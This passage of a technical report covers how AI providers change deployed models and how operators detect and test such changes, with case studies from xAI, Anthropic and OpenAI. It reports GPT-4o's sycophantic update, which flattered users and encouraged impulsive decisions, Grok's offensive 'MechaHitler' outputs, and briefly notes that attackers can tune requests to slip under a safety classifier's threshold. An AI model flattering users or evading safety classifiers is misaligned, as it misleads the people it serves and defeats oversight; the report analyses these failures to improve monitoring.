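The three incidents call for different controls. In February, xAI needed to require a second person's approval for every prompt change. By May it had a review process, but an employee could still change the live prompt without going through it, so the deployment software needed to enforce review. In July the change seems to have been an ordinary code update, and xAI did not call it unauthorized. The failure was more likely in identification, because a reviewer could not easily see that the code would alter Grok's instructions. xAI could guard against this by hashing the assembled instructions, excluding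 inserted posts and names, just before they reach the model, and blocking any instructions whose hash is not on an approved list. These diagnoses rest on xAI's own accounts, which no outsider has been able to check in detail.

Publishing the prompts helped less than xAI had hoped. The company has a public repository of them on GitHub, but Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* pointed out that the line about political correctness did not appear in the published history. He recommended that xAI's software update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Even a complete history would cover only the prompt, which is one entry in the manifest. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not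 changed. Fine-tuning or some other control outside the prompt could explain the difference.

xAI was also making other changes that month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on 8 July that the company had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. With several edits so close together, outsiders cannot easily judge how much each contributed. A week later Willison (2025) quoted an xAI statement about a further problem: when users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI edited the prompt again. The faulty instructions were gone, but their effects had come back through a search tool.

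### Snapshots, aliases and the limits of pinning

A firm that rents its model cannot approve the provider's changes, but it can often choose when to accept a new version by using a snapshot, which is a name for one fixed version. The alternative is an alias, a name that the provider can point to different versions over time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, a study of what AI providers disclose, found that DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Google and Anthropic also document that their aliases move to newer models.

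Customers cannot always tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias whose underlying model can change. Anthropic's identifiers have omitted the date since the Claude 4.6 generation but still refer to fixed snapshots. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) contrasts these with OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna tiers, which it describes as bands of capability whose underlying model can change. A versioned name can also become an alias when the provider retires the model. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), an anonymous blog post, DeepSeek planned to answer requests for deepseek-v4-pro with the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September 2026. If so, customers who had tested their products on V4 Pro would get a different model without changing their code.

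Requesting a snapshot by name is called pinning. It lets a firm choose when to test a new version, but only until the provider retires the old one. Anthropic guarantees 60 days' notice, so a firm that needs three months to approve a model has to start before the notice arrives. A firm that uses an alias avoids that deadline, but the model may change when nobody is ready to test it.

Pinning a model version also leaves much of the manifest unspecified. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on each. Two hosting companies serve OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Together AI in a 4-bit number format and Groq at a precision it does not disclose. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed reduces variation between answers, but neither prevents the provider from replacing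 the model.

Retirement dates also vary between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A manifest therefore has to record the host as well as the model.

### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). They define a silent update as a change to a system or its behaviour that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and a date.

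Their scorecard has 29 questions for the nine providers, worth up to 37 points, about subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. Four more questions apply only to hosts. One rater scored every answer from public documents and ordinary API access, using archived pages to fill some gaps, and linked each score to a dated source. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the providers independently.

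The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points, and OpenAI highest, with 23. Cohere scored 22 points but had a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

| What the provider makes public | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
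| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| An identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Behaviour changes to individual versions | 3 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

(The paper's text gives four providers for behaviour changes, but its tally gives three.)

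The last two entries matter most to anyone who relies on a published safety evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but does not connect those names to the API's dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard, because its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of that card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. At every provider, the model name in an API response is the provider's own statement, and outsiders cannot check that the weights, prompt and classifiers behind it are the ones the provider evaluated.

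Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed each model's numeric precision. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which the study treats as proof that exact identification is practical. A remote customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash.

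The individual answers are more informative than the ranking. A single point is worth 2.7 percentage points, so a second rater could easily have reversed the order of OpenAI and Cohere. The total also includes credit for practices such as long notice periods, which are weak evidence about silent updates. Because the scores rest on public evidence, a zero means the rater found no disclosure. It does not show that the provider keeps poor internal records, and the study does not estimate how often silent updates happen. The finding that none of the nine providers offers a way to match a served model to its evaluation is better supported, because the study searched for counterexamples on every criterion that all nine failed.

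Independent tests could fill part of the gap, but six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service or ban competing uses broadly enough to discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

### When a provider should disclose a change

Laws and voluntary codes often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining what counts as one. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

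| Trigger | What sets it off | Provider's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, retrieval, routing, tools or the tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

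The numerical thresholds in their proposal are illustrative. The component trigger looks the easiest to apply, since it requires no measurement and a company with a good manifest already has the information. It would have covered the May edit to Grok's prompt, but their list of components does not mention inference software or compiler flags, so only the drift trigger could have caught a fault like Anthropic's. Providers might also tune their systems to the drift tests while behaviour the tests do not measure changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private ones, though they do not expect this to solve the problem completely.

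They expect providers to object to the cost of compliance, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Providers could also object on grounds of security, pace and trade secrets.

Security is a good reason to withhold some details. An attacker who knows a classifier's threshold can adjust a request until its score falls just below that threshold. But a notice that version 15 replaced version 14 on a certain date helps an attacker very little, and a deployer who receives it knows to rerun its tests.

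Anthropic tried a more secretive approach with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the model's system card said that Anthropic would limit its effectiveness on requests related to building highly capable AI, by methods that included altering prompts and fine-tuning. Anthropic did not notify users when it did this. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that it had backed down. An update to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) on 11 June noted that Anthropic had "un-silenced" the limits. Hiding the limits on individual requests may have made them harder to evade, but it also meant that an honest evaluator could mistake deliberately weakened answers for the model's real ability. That risk seems to outweigh the benefit for a safeguard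 that changes the quality of an answer.

Rapid development is a reason not to document every change at length, but deployment software can log the component, version and date automatically. Deployers could not read hundreds of these entries a week, so the provider would also have to flag the changes most likely to affect behaviour.

A provider can protect trade secrets by publishing a hash of a prompt on the day it takes effect and showing the text only to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. If the value is short, the provider should add a long random string before hashing and give that string to the auditor too. Otherwise, anyone could find a threshold of 0.82 by hashing every number from 0.00 to 1.00 until one matched. A matching hash would prove that the provider had not rewritten its record afterwards, but the auditor would still need access to the servers to confirm that they used that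 prompt.

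## Testing and releasing a change to the serving configuration

An operator with an accurate manifest knows what is running, but not whether the next change will make the system worse. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by Google engineers on releasing changes to online services, reports that new program versions and new settings trigger most incidents. Operators still need to make changes, such as bug fixes and security patches. The chapter recommends releasing each change in stages, so that a fault affects few people before someone notices it.

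### The release procedure

A team starts by classifying the change, because the kind of change determines what counts as a pass.

| Kind of change | Examples | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Not meant to alter answers | New chips, a compiler setting, a cache | Accuracy stays the same, within noise |
| Meant to alter answers | An edited prompt, a new model version | The intended gain appears and no important type of task gets worse |
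| Alters a safeguard | A new classifier threshold, a new route | Detection and false-positive rates stay within limits on every route |
| Emergency repair | A return to the last approved baseline | Service recovers, and the full tests follow |

The team then runs the old and new configurations on a regression set, a fixed list of tasks that covers the system's main uses and its past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running this set automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the search ranking changes, and after major updates to the documents behind the search. The team checks the results for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of personal data, and doesn't require identical text because that would rule out nearly every change, including good ones.

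A regression set covers only the failures that somebody has already seen or imagined, so broader quality and safety tests come next. The team should keep the results for each type of task separate, because a single average can hide a decline on one type. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) measured how additions to a prompt affected valid JSON (a structured format that other programs read), proper use of cited sources, and instruction following. The additions improved some of these measures and worsened others.

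A change that passes goes to a small share of live traffic, called the canary group, while the rest stays on the old version as a control. In Google's example, a bad release fails 20% of the requests it receives, so if the canary gets 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. This limits the harm to users but makes the fault easy to miss in the overall error rate, so the monitoring has to report each version separately. The two versions also have to run at the same time, because comparing Monday's results with Sunday's would mix the effect of the release with the difference between weekday and weekend users. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that inputs shift even during a simultaneous comparison, so its framework treats the length of the comparison and the margin that triggers a rollback as settings to test by experiment.

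In a conversation, an answer from the canary may change what the user asks next. If the control handles that question, the canary has affected the control's results. Keeping each conversation on one version avoids this, but requests within a conversation are related, so the analysis has to treat each conversation as a cluster.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests giving a prompt change 5 to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, but some faults take longer to appear. Google advises running this kind of trial, called a canary, for at least as long as the longest single task, which for an agent may be many hours. It also advises including a busy period in this waiting time, known as the soak, because some faults appear only under heavy load. Google recommends running one canary at a time and judging it on no more than about a dozen measures, since operators learn to ignore a check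 that keeps raising false alarms.

If the canary shows no problems, the team widens the release in steps, perhaps to 25% and then to everyone. Crashes and failed requests are the best measures for the first small step. Subtler measures need more traffic, so the team can leave them for later steps.

The old version has to stay ready to serve throughout the release. One way to do this is blue/green deployment, which keeps two complete copies of the system and moves traffic between them, but needs twice as many machines. The team should practise rolling back before it has to, because a rollback can fail too. For example, the old software may be unable to read data the new software wrote, such as an agent's stored memory.

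There is little published evidence on how well such gates work. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an automated gate that made 38 release decisions in four weeks. The first two were to roll back, when a measure of evidence coverage had fallen to 50%, below the 56% cut-off. The other 36 were approvals, and no approved build later triggered a rollback. But the gate's own criteria determined what would trigger one, so this result provides little evidence about faults outside those criteria.

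### When a different output is a fault

The simplest comparison between two versions is the share of requests whose outcome differs. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed systems, define it as

D = Pr[o_old(x) ≠ o_new(x)]

where o(x) is the outcome a version chooses for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. An operator estimates D by running both versions on the regression set and dividing the number of changed outcomes by the number of tasks. Abbas and colleagues stress that a value above zero is not itself a failure, because an update may change outcomes for the better. D identifies the requests that someone should inspect. It also misses some faults: if both versions answer but the new answer is wrong, the type of outcome hasn't changed. Scoring each answer as right or wrong closes that gap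 where a correct answer is known.

Suppose the insurance firm's approved baseline passes 463 of 500 tasks. A new version fails 18 tasks that the old one passed, and passes 15 that the old one failed. The outcome has changed on 33 tasks, so D is 6.6%, but the score has dropped by only three tasks. If the versions were equally good, each changed task would be equally likely to be a new failure or a new pass. The chance of 18 or more new failures among the 33 would then be about 36%, so this result is no evidence of a decline. If there had been 25 new failures and 8 new passes, D would still be 6.6%, but the chance of at least that many new failures would be about 0.2%.

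This calculation is a version of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied it to faster ways of serving language models at Amazon. They first repeated a run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 25,282 tasks without changing anything, and 1.3% of the scores changed. Switching the serving software or the chips changed up to 2.8%. These changes occur because tiny rounding differences can make a model pick a different token. None of these runs was significantly worse.

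They then tested two 8-bit versions of the same model. One changed 8.7% of the scores with no loss of accuracy. The other, which used 8-bit numbers for the model's attention calculations and their stored results, changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy. It got about 1,240 tasks newly wrong and 1,040 newly right. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 trials. Rejecting any release with more than 5% of scores changed would have blocked both versions, while tolerating any accuracy loss under two points would have let both through.

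An overall gain can also hide many individual losses. A negative flip is a task that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates within families of small open-weight models, with average gains of 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, the older models had solved 43 to 125 of the coding problems that Sheng and Lu kept for analysis, and the newer models each failed 10 to 17 of those. In another test, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

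Running each task once is a poor way to tell which tasks have changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Llama the same 2,000 questions ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher on average, but it reliably improved on 11.0% of questions and reliably got worse on 10.3%, and its overall physics score fell. A single run at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the questions it flagged had not reliably changed. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question give adequate reliability. The results for a pair of Qwen models are less certain, because shuffling the version labels produced as many losses by chance as the real comparison found.

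The firm should not decide whether to release the change from the totals alone. *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats improving an agent as a series of releases, bases each release decision on which tasks newly fail and which newly pass. If one of the insurance firm's 18 new failures disclosed another customer's claim, the firm should stop the release regardless of the p-value.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of August and September 2025

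According to its 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic used much of this procedure and still served degraded answers for weeks. It normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, engineers' spot checks and canary groups, but three overlapping faults got past all of them.

The routing error began on 5 August, when the router started to send about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work among servers, sent many more ordinary requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message, and some had many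 because of the sticky routing. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September, and it reached the last platform by 18 September.

On 25 August Anthropic also put a faulty setting on its servers that use TPUs, Google's accelerator chips. An optimisation for speed occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to a question in English could have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the setting back. Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

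An attempted repair exposed the compiler fault. In December 2024 engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they released new sampling code that corrected the precision mismatch causing the problem, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and model configurations, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic rolled the code back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but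 rolled the code back there as a precaution.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a run containing a bad token could still pass. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback until late in the month, when Anthropic opened an investigation. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

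Anthropic has since built evaluations that distinguish working from broken software more reliably, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Testing in production matters most for the routing error, because a test sent directly to a healthy server bypasses the router. The compiler fault also suggests that the removal of an old workaround should be tested and released as a separate change.

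### How many runs a test needs

Sample size alone makes a small fault like the early routing error hard to find. If an operator tests each version on n independent runs and both have a pass rate near p, the difference between the two scores has variance 2p(1 − p)/n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop d at the 5% level, the drop must be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80%. Solving for n gives

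n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

runs for each version. Halving the drop therefore quadruples the number of runs.

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose the normal pass rate is 70% and misrouting halves it to 35%.

| What the test measures | Drop | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| A general decline of 3 points | 3 points | 3,700 |
| All requests, with 16% misrouted | 5.6 points | 1,100 |
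| All requests, with 0.8% misrouted | 0.28 points | 430,000 |
| Only requests that reach the wrong servers | 35 points | About 30 |

At 0.8%, the fault was almost invisible in an average, although it was severe for the people it affected. Kübler and colleagues calculate that pairing the runs task by task reduces the variance about fivefold for a typical optimised model. Even so, if 10% of the scores change between versions, a paired test needs about 870 tasks to detect the 3-point drop and 100,000 to detect the 0.28-point drop.

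Researchers also recommend dropping test tasks whose scores never change. When they ran MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions, ten times with a little added randomness, 5,604 questions always gave the same result. The remaining 6,428 still caught 89% of the changed scores in one degraded version of the model. Dropping the unchanging tasks works well for testing numerical changes to a model. For prompt changes, it seems wiser to keep some tasks that the system always passes, since a bad instruction can make it fail those too.

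A targeted test needs far fewer runs when a fault is concentrated in a small part of the traffic. If the fault affects a share f of requests, testing only those requests reduces the number of runs by a factor of 1/f², or about 15,600 when f is 0.8%. The operator does not need to know in advance which part is faulty. If the log records the server pool for each request, about 3,800 graded live requests should include 30 from the faulty pool, which is enough to expose it. The same approach works for chip types, input lengths, languages and tool calls. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, so an operator who checks 100 groups should use a significance threshold of 0.0005 instead of 0.05. That roughly doubles the runs needed per group, which is still far fewer than an untargeted test needs.

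A test for an event that should never happen can need even fewer runs. If one answer in 1,000 contains stray Thai characters, a sample of 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Detecting the same fault from a drop in the pass rate would take nearly 7 million runs per version, even if every corrupted answer failed its task. The test needs exceptions for legitimate cases, such as a request for a translation.

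Averages are better at detecting a small decline spread across all requests, because no single group stands out. They can also catch some faults that nobody thought to write a targeted test for. An operator therefore needs both kinds of test. Once the average test can detect the smallest general decline that matters, further effort is better spent on targeted tests.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

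Half a year later, Anthropic again traced weeks of complaints to three overlapping changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the changes were in Claude Code and two related products, and that the model API was unaffected this time.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster for most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss in capability. It announced the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

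The caching bug followed on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, it discarded the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and use tools oddly. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

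Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that always opens a fresh session would miss it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and released a fix on 10 April. A short test could have targeted the bug by opening a session, moving the clock forward by an hour, sending two messages and checking that the reasoning from the first was still there for the second.

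On 16 April, with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the line on 20 April. If the 3% means percentage points, a test would need the 3,700 unpaired runs in the table to detect the drop reliably, and it would have to measure an ability that the line affected.

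Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continue testing the effect of individual lines. It will also add a soak period and a gradual release for any change that might trade away capability. More employees will use the public version of Claude Code instead of a version for testing new features. The company also tested its automated reviewer on the faulty caching code. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case.

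Users had been complaining since early March, and Anthropic credits their specific, reproducible reports with identifying the faults. But it communicated poorly with them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic executives at first attributed the problems to deliberate changes that they said were in the public changelog, and that some customers felt the company was blaming them.

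Outside measurements don't establish how bad the decline was. Nolan reports that the head of one security firm told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan gives few details of how the team calculated it. The security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, against 51% with the older Opus 4.1. Veracode compared models, so its result can't isolate the effect of Anthropic's changes to the product.

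### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

A larger sample does not help when the test measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update changed the model's weights, so it wasn't strictly a serving configuration change, but it went through a similar release process and reached users under the same model name.

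OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested candidate models before release. Each candidate went through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model. For the sycophantic update, the automated results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the automated and A/B results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

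The favourable A/B test results and the sycophancy probably had a common source. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An A/B test that counts the same kind of approval will tend to give flattering answers higher scores, so testing the update on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in it.

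The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The prompt edit was a sensible first step because it was quick, but it was also another untested change to a faulty system.

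OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle updates. It had not proactively announced this one because it expected the effect to be small.

### Gates for accepting a provider's new version

A deployer sees none of this internal testing, and the provider's tests don't cover the deployer's own tasks. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that deployers write their own rules for accepting a new version. In their proposal, a production contract states what the system must do, and a regression suite groups test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A compatibility gate then compares each group's result with the contract, so a good score in one group cannot make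 up for a bad score in another. For a coding assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of database code should pass its tests, all JSON should be valid and no code should fail the security checks.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable between models, but JSON tasks often broke. Some models returned nothing or wrapped their output in extra data, and one wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but a single failure could also come from randomness or, because they tested through Claude's web interface, from an edit to the app's system prompt.

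They acknowledge that their thresholds are based on intuition, and the 100% and 0% limits need particular care. A model that breaks the format once in 100 answers has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so a clean result doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The same gate would, about a quarter of the time, reject a model that fails only once in 1,000 answers. For faults that ordinary code can detect, such as invalid JSON, checking every live answer and retrying the bad ones is safer than relying on a perfect test score.

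If the insurance firm pins its model, it can run the old and new snapshots side by side during the provider's notice period. After the regression suite, it could copy live questions to the new snapshot and discard the answers, a technique called traffic teeing. This tests the snapshot realistically without showing customers its answers, but it is safe only when the tools cannot change anything. The firm's claims lookup is read-only, so a copied request does no harm, but a tool that issued refunds would pay them twice. The firm can then run its own canary, with the old snapshot as the control. If it uses an alias instead of pinning, it may have no old version to compare against or return to.

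The firm might also keep the old model for requests on which the new one is likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In the best case they highlight, this caught 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In other cases, the old model fixed some errors but made nearly as many on requests that the new one had answered correctly. No single warning sign worked for every task and update, and they chose the signs after seeing the results. Most of the signs also require access to a model's internal probabilities, which rented models often don't expose.

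If a new version fails the gate, the firm can stay on the old snapshot while it adjusts its prompt or the workflow around the model, then repeat the tests. Running the gate as soon as a new version appears leaves the most time for this work.

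## Detecting changes in a served model and in its inputs

A release gate works only on changes the operator knows about, and a firm that rents its model may get no notice of a change. The firm can look for unannounced changes by sending the same requests repeatedly and comparing the answers, but an unchanged model often gives different answers to the same request.

### Why identical requests get different answers

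At ordinary temperatures, most of the variation between answers comes from random sampling. Answers often vary even at temperature zero, where there is no such sampling, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

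Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects the common explanation that a language model's outputs vary for identical inputs because a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions. A GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time, and a model's ordinary calculations include no step in which the finishing order matters.

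The variation comes from batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size rises and falls with demand. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small one, the software may keep the cores busy by splitting each sum among several of them and then adding the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. The claims clerk's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this account with measurements on NVIDIA GPUs. Repeated runs matched unless the software used a now rare type of addition that does depend on finishing order. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the output.

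The rounding differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the next token the answers diverged, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In total there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

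A single changed token usually alters everything after it, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched in sequence after it. Long answers are therefore a poor basis for an exact comparison.

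Mixed hardware adds more variation. Even with a fixed batch, a different GPU or software version may round results differently. Providers often spread requests over several types of machine, as Anthropic does with its three families of chips.

### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the GPU routines so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this method, called batch-invariant inference, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but inference was slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one, 62% longer than normal.

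Two widely used open-source inference programs, SGLang and vLLM, have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, but on a different workload, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the earlier one. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends the feature mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature. In an earlier version of vLLM, the feature required NVIDIA's H-series or B-series chips, but it now also runs on older NVIDIA chips and some AMD and Intel chips.

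Guaranteeing identical answers for one user can slow the server for others who didn't ask for them. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in fixed-size blocks and discards any that don't match. It checks only the requests that need determinism, and more than half of those had no tokens discarded.

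Other developers report less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding every batch to a fixed size during generation and claims 15 to 324% more output than batch-invariant inference. DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into both training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. Most of these figures come from people promoting their own methods, and the early routines were unoptimised, so the long-term overhead is uncertain. Image generators have the same problem, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) identifies no equivalent fix that anyone has evaluated for them.

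An operator that runs its own servers in a deterministic mode can detect changes simply by storing the exact answers to a few hundred prompts and rerunning them later. Any mismatch on the same type of machine means that the weights, software or settings have changed or that the hardware is faulty. A firm that rents its model usually cannot turn on deterministic mode, so it has to use statistics to separate real changes from noise.

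### Three ways to test an endpoint

An endpoint is the address at which a provider serves a particular model. The most familiar way to test one for changes is to run a benchmark repeatedly and compare the scores. The results are easy to interpret, but frequent testing is expensive. Daily-Bench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A benchmark also records only whether each answer was right, so the score may stay the same even when the style or wording changes a lot.

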